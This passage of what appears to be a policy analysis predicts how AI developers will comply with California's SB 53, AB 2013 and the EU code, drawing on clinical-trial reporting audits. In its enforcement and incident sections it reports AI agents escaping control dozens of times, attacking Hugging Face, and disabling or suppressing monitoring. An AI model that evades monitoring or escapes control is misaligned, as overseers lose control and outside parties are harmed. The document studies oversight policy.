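| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Model card, mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks | No, SB 53 was not yet in force |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | System card, same day | None | Apparently yes, since OpenAI said that it complied with SB 53 |
| Attack on Hugging Face ends, 13 July 2026 | OpenAI's announcement, 21 July 2026 | 8 days | No, SB 53 requires only confidential reports of incidents |
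| Same attack | OpenAI's technical report, 26 August 2026 | 44 days | No |

Two releases are far too few to calculate a compliance rate, and they don't show whether developers met the deadline for the main releases of autumn 2026. OpenAI had often published system cards on release day before SB 53 existed, so the law may not be why it was on time in February.

A larger audit would have to account for staged releases. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 20 business customers on 1 September, publishes the system card on 8 September, and opens the model to everyone on 15 September. The card comes out a week before the public launch, but under SB 53 it is a week late unless those customers had the model mainly to help develop or evaluate it. An auditor who took the release date from news coverage of the public launch would miss the violation.

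The auditor would also have to save a copy of each document when it appeared. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of an entry, but a company can replace a file on its own website, and later readers may not be able to tell what the first version contained.

A card that appears on time can also lack required information. For example, a large developer's card that contained only benchmark scores would omit the assessments of catastrophic risk. If no card appears, the developer may have broken the law, or it may believe the model falls below the computing threshold. Auditors of clinical trials had the same difficulty determining how many trials were required to report results.

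### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

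OpenAI's framework sorts models by the risks they pose. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm, especially if they automated its use. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against misalignment, such as a model acting deceptively, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

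OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. The company had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

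The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show this, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI did at least publish its interpretation when it released the model, which allowed critics to challenge it within days. But a framework doesn't constrain a company much if the company can decide what the framework means in the document that accompanies a release. OpenAI could have amended the framework beforehand. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

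If the dispute reached a court, a judge could accept that OpenAI honestly believed it was complying and still decide that it had broken its framework. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a large developer's compliance with its framework, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so OpenAI's sincerity might matter only to that part of the dispute.

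The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but it would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The allegation shows that outsiders can find a possible violation, but it doesn't prove that one occurred.

The Midas Project compared what OpenAI had promised with what it appeared to have done, much as Goldacre's team compared the outcomes in journal articles with those that researchers had planned. This release would have passed a check of dates alone.

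### Studies of the frameworks and the EU code

Outsiders can also compare versions of the same framework. *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study, is about changes that frontier developers make to their safety frameworks without disclosing them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish material changes. Not every undisclosed change is a violation, however, because some are too small to be material and others came before the law took effect. To measure compliance, researchers would have to judge whether each change was material.

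Companies can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties. The Code covers documentation and copyright and, for the most advanced models, risk assessment, security and the reporting of serious incidents. By January 2026 many developers had signed, but Meta and Chinese AI companies had not, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

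A list of signatories is a poor measure of compliance. A company can sign the Code and then fail to follow it, and a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act but may do so in another way. Some of the Code's commitments are also hard to check. Signatories must obtain independent outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. To check a company's claim that it couldn't find any, an outsider would need to know whom it had approached and what terms it had offered.

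### xAI's suit against the training-data law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged AB 2013 before the law took effect. On 29 December 2025, three days before the first training-data summaries were due, it sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

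National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) sets out xAI's main arguments. The company said its choice of training data was a trade secret, so forcing it to disclose the data would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and that consumers cared more about how a product performed than how a company had trained it. Mondaq adds that xAI considered the law unconstitutionally vague.

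The trade-secret argument is plausible for a detailed list of datasets, which could help a competitor copy xAI's methods. It is weaker for the "high-level summary" that AB 2013 requires. In that summary, a developer may give the amount of data as a range and describe the general types of data. It must also disclose whether it bought or licensed the datasets and whether they contain synthetic data, but these facts alone would probably not let a competitor reproduce a model.

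xAI had more reason to complain about vagueness. Mondaq notes that it remains unclear how much detail each part of the summary needs. A cautious company can't be sure that its summary is sufficient, while a less cautious one could publish a few general sentences and claim to have complied.

Apart from competition, companies also have a legal reason to be vague. A developer that states that its datasets contain copyrighted works may help the owners of those works sue it. Sponsors of clinical trials rarely face this problem, because a results table is seldom evidence that the trial infringed someone's rights.

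By mid-March 2026 Judge Bernal had denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, so the state could enforce AB 2013 against the company while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, The American Bazaar reported. The decision did not finally settle whether the law is constitutional. We also can't infer from the suit whether xAI published a summary, because a company can challenge a requirement in court while complying with it.

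### What the enforcers have done

California Attorney General Bonta began preparing for AI cases before SB 53 took effect. In late 2025, he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

In September 2026 California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

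California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The FDA was slower, taking at least nine months to get from a Pre-Notice to a Notice in every case with known dates. But the attack attracted wide attention, and an enforcer may be much slower to act on a missing document that nobody is discussing.

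The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. This choice fits the allegations, which are mainly about unsafe testing and misleading safety claims. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents, follow their own frameworks and report incidents, so it is less useful to the state for arguing that the testing itself was dangerous.

The fines under the unfair competition law are small. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation it proves, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be:

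80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by treating each misled customer as one. The state also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. These demands probably matter more to the company than the fines.

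OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. Other developers may well have had similar incidents, but that wouldn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

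Attorneys general in other states are also investigating breaches linked to OpenAI's models. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of eight states sued the company in separate courts, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Those lawsuits concern harm to users of a product, so we can learn little from them about how states will enforce duties to publish documents. None of the California steps described here is a penalty under SB 53.

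The EU's AI Act doesn't require the European Commission to announce when it asks a company for documents, so the Commission could have been questioning companies without announcing it.

### What outsiders cannot see

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint in the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If these figures are right, the public knew about no more than a third of them.

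OpenAI didn't necessarily break the law by withholding the rest. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report incidents publicly, and its narrow definition of an incident would usually exclude an escape that hurt nobody. Without descriptions of the 80 incidents, we can't say how many OpenAI had to report.

California Attorney General Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the office claims that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. But if the state's description is accurate,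 even a regulator with a subpoena may struggle to find out what happened inside a company.

In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI may have had to report this to California under SB 53, if a model used deception in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Because those reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one, decided it didn't have to, or missed the deadline.

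Outsiders know just as little about the summaries of risk from internal use. A large developer that assessed these risks and followed the law's default schedule would have sent the state about three summaries between January and the end of September 2026. To tell whether one was late, an outsider would need to know the date it arrived and the company's own schedule, if it had set one, but neither has to be public.

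The incidents that become public are probably unrepresentative. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. An attack on another company is more likely to become known than a failure inside a developer's own network, because the victim can notice and report it. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

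Developers also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents that nobody else has noticed. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that public reports can lead to hostile media coverage, which may encourage companies to obscure important safety information. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The promise is voluntary, and outsiders would need another source of information about OpenAI's incidents to check whether the company keeps it.

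California's anonymized totals of incident reports will help only a little. If the state announces that it reviewed three reports, the public won't know whether only three critical incidents occurred or developers failed to report others.

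## How far the trial record predicts AI compliance

In the 2019 audit, trial sponsors missed the deadline for about 59% of the results they owed. AI developers will probably do much better at publishing a safety document when they launch a model, because they have more staff and a larger audience. The trial record is a better guide to which duties they will neglect than to how often they will comply. It suggests most failures will be in reporting things outsiders can't easily see, such as a bad test result or an incident inside the company.

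### Proposals modeled on the trial registry

Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" where organizations would register new AI products and major updates before release. They would also assess the psychological, ethical and social effects, and could deploy a high-risk system only if it met thresholds for safety and trust. That is stricter than the real ClinicalTrials.gov, which has no power to hold back a drug. The one-page outline doesn't discuss how often trial sponsors fail to report.

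Vulcano, Holmes and colleagues, in *Accelerate AI Trust*, propose a narrower registry that would record how well AI tools work when used to run clinical trials. They credit mandates such as the FDAAA with bringing negative findings into the public record "even when they are commercially inconvenient". But the audits show that many results, good or bad, are reported late or not at all. The proposed registry would be voluntary, so it would have even less force than the law it is modeled on.

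The Carnegie Endowment (2023) supported a registry for frontier models by pointing to precedents in other industries, namely the registration of securities dealers and of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national registries that would collect details such as a model's size, architecture and training data. Both proposals aim mainly to help governments learn more about what developers are building.

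Some researchers have borrowed methods from clinical trials. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses blinded scoring and preregistration (recording the planned analysis before seeing the results). It calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

These proposals use clinical trials as a model for what to record or how to test. Whether developers would comply is a separate question. The answers below are inferences from the trial evidence and the few AI cases so far, and the probabilities are rough judgments, not published estimates.

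### Reasons to expect the same failures

SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and relies on government bodies to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, argues that this combines flexibility with independent accountability. But SB 53 doesn't require any official to read a transparency report. Even at the trial registry, where staff review every set of results by hand, errors that look plausible still get through.

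Disputes over which trials the law covered made it hard to count violations. The AI laws already have a similar problem with which incidents they cover. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. If the best-known AI incident of the year didn't have to be reported, a developer can plausibly argue that a smaller one doesn't either.

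Like the FDA, California's attorney general has discretion and other priorities. His office says it opened an investigation in January into sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and that it is ready to enforce new laws on children's companion chatbots and toys. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* describes a program to build the office's own AI expertise, which should help. Even so, the office will find it hard to give a late document as much attention as harm to children.

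Finally, disclosure can hurt the company that discloses. California based its suit against OpenAI partly on the company's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Another developer could decide to record and publish as little as possible. That would be risky, because the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and misleading the public. But a company might still risk a later accusation rather than give the state evidence now.

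### Testing the differences against the trial evidence

The FDA has to watch thousands of sponsors, whereas *Silent Revision* found only twelve developers that had published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. One official could read every document they publish at a launch. In one study of trial reporting, the largest sponsors had almost twelve times the odds of the smallest of reporting on time, which gives some support to the idea that large organizations comply more. But the study measured size by the number of trials a sponsor had registered, not by its revenue, so the largest sponsors had a lot of practice and probably permanent staff for the job. A rich AI developer can hire such staff but may choose not to.

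Because there are so few AI developers, one company's policy can also change the overall record. xAI published no account of the changes in any of the four framework revisions that *Silent Revision* examined. One such company among thousands of trial sponsors would hardly affect the average.

For predicting AI compliance, the cause of the missing trial results matters more than the number of companies. Much of the failure to report results seems to come from inertia at universities. Frontier AI developers have no close equivalent of the underfunded academic trial, so their failures should be rarer, but a larger share will probably be deliberate. The trial audits can't distinguish results that were withheld on purpose from results that someone forgot to report, so they are a poor guide to how common deliberate failures will be.

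When an AI model is released publicly, a missing document is easy to notice. The press was reporting the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex five days after the model's release. But the trial record suggests that visibility isn't enough to bring prompt enforcement. Outsiders publicly named Duchesnay's overdue trial in 2018, and the FDA didn't send its Pre-Notice until 2026. A missing AI document would attract more attention than that trial did, at least for a famous model, though it might attract almost none for a minor update.

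The timing of the duty also makes compliance easier for AI developers than for trial sponsors. AI disclosures are due when a model launches, when the people who tested it usually still work on it, while trial results are due up to a year after the trial ends. University teams complied well when journals made registration a condition of publication, but the AI laws have no equivalent of journal editors, who could refuse to publish unregistered trials, so that success only partly carries over.

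There is less evidence that press attention will produce compliance. Some universities improved greatly after campaigners exposed them, but the latest campaign was followed by an average gain of only about two percentage points. Far more journalists watch AI companies, which also have more customers who might care. But journalists can't see whether a confidential summary reached a state office, so they couldn't report a missing one.

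### When withholding would pay

A company that cared only about money would break a disclosure duty if the expected cost of the violation was lower than the cost of complying. We can write the expected cost of a violation as:

*q* × (*f* × *F* + *L*)

Here *q* is the chance that someone discovers the violation, *f* is the chance of a fine after discovery, *F* is the size of the fine, and *L* is whatever else the company would lose, such as customers or the trust of regulators.

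The examples below set *F* at $1 million, the most that California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows per violation. They set *f* at 10%, which is high given that the FDA's 232 Pre-Notices had produced no fines. The other numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Violation | Cost of complying instead | Chance of discovery (*q*) | Other losses if discovered (*L*) | Expected cost of the violation |
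|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document at launch | $0.1 million | 95% | $10 million | $9.6 million |
| Document omits a bad test result | $5 million | 5% | $20 million | $1.0 million |
| Unreported incident | $2 million | 10% | $50 million | $5.0 million |

The fine adds only $95,000 to the expected cost of not publishing a launch document, slightly less than the cost of writing one. The reason to publish is almost entirely reputational. If these numbers are even roughly right, a large developer will publish something at launch even if it never expects a fine.

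Reputation instead discourages the company from disclosing the bad test result. Disclosure would lose it $5 million, perhaps through cancelled contracts or lawsuits, and it would probably get away with leaving the result out. Raising the maximum fine to $10 million, as an earlier version of SB 53 proposed, would increase the expected cost of leaving it out from $1.0 million to only $1.05 million. Even a European fine of $600 million, or 3% of $20 billion in revenue, would increase it to just $4 million. Under the California fine, the chance of discovery would have to rise from 5% to about 25% for disclosure to be cheaper.

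Reporting the incident is better for the company than hiding it if the chance of discovery is only slightly above about 4%. That chance depends on whether employees would talk. NPR reports that California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If a company succeeded in doing that, hiding incidents would become more attractive. Confidentiality makes reporting to the state less harmful to the company, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a report is missing.

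Developers have the least incentive to comply when they must disclose training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that they may rationally break disclosure rules to avoid more serious liability under copyright or privacy law. If a missing training data summary counted as one violation, even a guaranteed $2,500 fine would be trivial next to the cost of a copyright suit.

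Many companies obey laws as a matter of routine, and an employee who prepares a safety document may never consider the expected fine. The trial record also gives some reason for caution about predicting compliance from expected penalties and gains, since companies had stronger commercial reasons than universities to hide results and still reported more often.

### Predictions for each duty

The predictions in the table cover large developers and are based on evidence available in late 2026. A "flagship" is the most capable model a developer offers to customers at the time.

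| Duty | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch documents | At least 90% of new flagship models released in 2027 have one by release day | 85% | An audit that finds more than 10% missing or late |
| Updates for modified models | At least a quarter of the 2027 updates that developers advertise as major improvements have no new or revised report that day | 65% | An audit that finds reports for more than three quarters |
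| Framework revisions | For revisions made in 2027, developers' accounts fail to identify at least half of the material changes | 75% | A repeat of the *Silent Revision* study that finds less than half |
| Incident reports | California's first yearly total includes fewer than ten critical incidents reported by developers | 75% | A total of ten or more |
| Confidential summaries | At least three quarters of those due to California in 2027 arrive on time | 60% | Official figures or court records that show more than a quarter late or missing |
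| Content | Most flagship documents from 2027 lack details an expert would need to check the main tests for dangerous capabilities | 85% | An independent review that finds enough detail in at least half |
| First penalty | No developer pays a penalty under SB 53 before 2029 | 65% | A judgment or settlement that includes one |

The main reason for optimism that AI developers will comply with rules on launch documents is how the likely penalties compare with the gains from not complying. Failures are most likely with staged releases, where an auditor would first have to decide whether early access for business customers counted as deployment.

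Compliance is harder to predict for updates. Developers set their own tests for when a change requires a new report, and they may release updates often. Trial sponsors had clearer rules about coverage and still often misunderstood them. This suggests that developers will miss some reports on updates, but adding a page to an existing system card takes little work, so the prediction could easily be wrong. A missing report would also not prove a violation, since the developer might reasonably consider the change too small to require one.

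*Silent Revision* provides direct evidence on framework revisions by comparing successive versions of the frameworks with what developers had announced about the changes. Developers didn't properly identify 64% of the material changes. The share was 30% under a more lenient standard, which accepted an announcement that named the commitment or its general type even if it didn't say how the commitment had changed. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers failed to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

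These figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person independently coded the changes. Some of the revisions came before SB 53 took effect, but the law probably won't change the pattern much, because it requires companies to justify a modified framework, not to list what changed. A company can give an honest reason for a revision and still leave readers to find the weakened commitments themselves.

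Developers will probably report few incidents, because so few will meet the legal definition. Reporting is not hard, since a developer has to give only basic facts, such as a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But the deadline runs from discovery, so it may never start for an escape that nobody notices, and a company that monitors its models badly will owe fewer reports. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before the Hugging Face attack.

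The reports that the law requires from companies will probably be late or missing more often than launch documents (about 70% confidence). Investigators could refute this by comparing a sample of companies' internal logs with their filings and finding that nearly all the reports arrived on time. Members of the public can submit reports too, so a total that combines both sources wouldn't settle the question.

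Confidential summaries resemble the studies that the FDA orders after approving a drug, because a particular office is waiting for them. Most of those studies run on schedule, and a summary takes much less work than a clinical study. But a developer can choose its own reporting schedule, and might claim that it made no assessment to summarize. The summaries may also lack detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) found little guidance on what developers should reveal about the models they use internally, and recommends covering capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

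Published reports will probably lack detail as well, since SB 53 asks only for summaries of the risk assessments. Most first submissions to the trial registry fail its review, even with its detailed tables. Developers also have more freedom than trial sponsors to choose their analysis. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety result, so readers need to know how the developer chose its method. A reviewer could score the published reports against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in model documents.

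The prediction about penalties is the least certain of the seven. The FDA has never fined anyone for late or missing trial results, but Bonta's quick suit over the Hugging Face attack suggests that California may be much more willing to act. However, he can collect an SB 53 penalty only through a civil action, and a contested case could run past 2028. As International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes, no court has yet ruled on the claims in the current suit, which relies on other laws. If the prediction fails, the most likely cause is a quick settlement that includes an SB 53 penalty. An early penalty would probably follow a visible incident rather than a missing document.

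### Design choices the trial evidence favors

States could enforce the launch duty by, for example, requiring a developer to file its report and get an automatic receipt before offering a new model to the public. Journal editors and the NIH gained influence over researchers in a similar way, by controlling something the researchers still wanted. But the editors' rule also produced entries with blank fields, so a receipt would need at least a check for required sections. If officials also judged the contents, they could delay useful products, and the government would gain considerable power over what companies release. Neither version would apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

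A public register of covered models would make audits easier. It could list each model's release date, the date of its report, and any claim that an update was too small to need one. Auditors of trials never had reliable information about which trials were exempt, so they spent years arguing over how many should have reported. Developers would object that a register reveals commercial plans. The state could limit this by publishing an entry only when the model is released, but outsiders would then learn nothing about unreleased models.

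Fixed templates help readers find missing information, as the trial registry's tables of adverse events do. A template for AI reports could include a table listing each test's model version, scoring method and result. *Silent Revision* also recommends requiring a list of changes with every framework revision. But a template directs attention to what its designers expected. The trial registry's form handled withdrawals poorly for this reason, and an AI template could become outdated within months.

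Developers could record their planned tests before running them, and auditors could later compare the plan with the report. This would make it harder to choose a favorable scoring method after seeing the results. *Reproducibility* (2025) supports a preregistration mandate for AI research, but notes that publishing venues and reviewers would have to agree to it. Recording a plan achieves little if nobody reads it. *RegCheck* (2026) says reviewers seem to avoid comparing plans with papers because of the work involved, and proposes using language models to help. Safety testers may need to change their tests when a model behaves unexpectedly, so a rule could allow changes that the developer declares, as journals can for trials. Plans for dangerous tests might also have to stay confidential.

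Prompt letters are probably the cheapest improvement, given how trial sponsors responded to the academics' emails and the FDA's Pre-Notices. A state office would have perhaps a dozen developers to watch, so it could send a letter within a week whenever a document is missing. However, companies might treat the letter as the real deadline, as trial sponsors can do with a Notice. A modest automatic fine for lateness would make them less likely to wait, although they would still need a way to contest mistakes.

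Letters won't help with incidents the state has never heard of. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. OpenAI has asked the state to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, including for behavior that could bypass another company's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would probably reveal more incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but the state wouldn't learn of them through monitoring alone. Companies would have to report them under a broader definition of a reportable incident, though a small office would then have many more reports to sort through.

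Independent auditors could check a sample of AI developers' internal logs against the reports the state received. The trial record supports this only indirectly, because no audit of the registry could examine companies' internal records. Developers would reasonably worry about leaks of trade secrets and security weaknesses. If the state chose the auditors, they would feel less pressure to please developers, but the state would need enough qualified people who don't already work for those developers.
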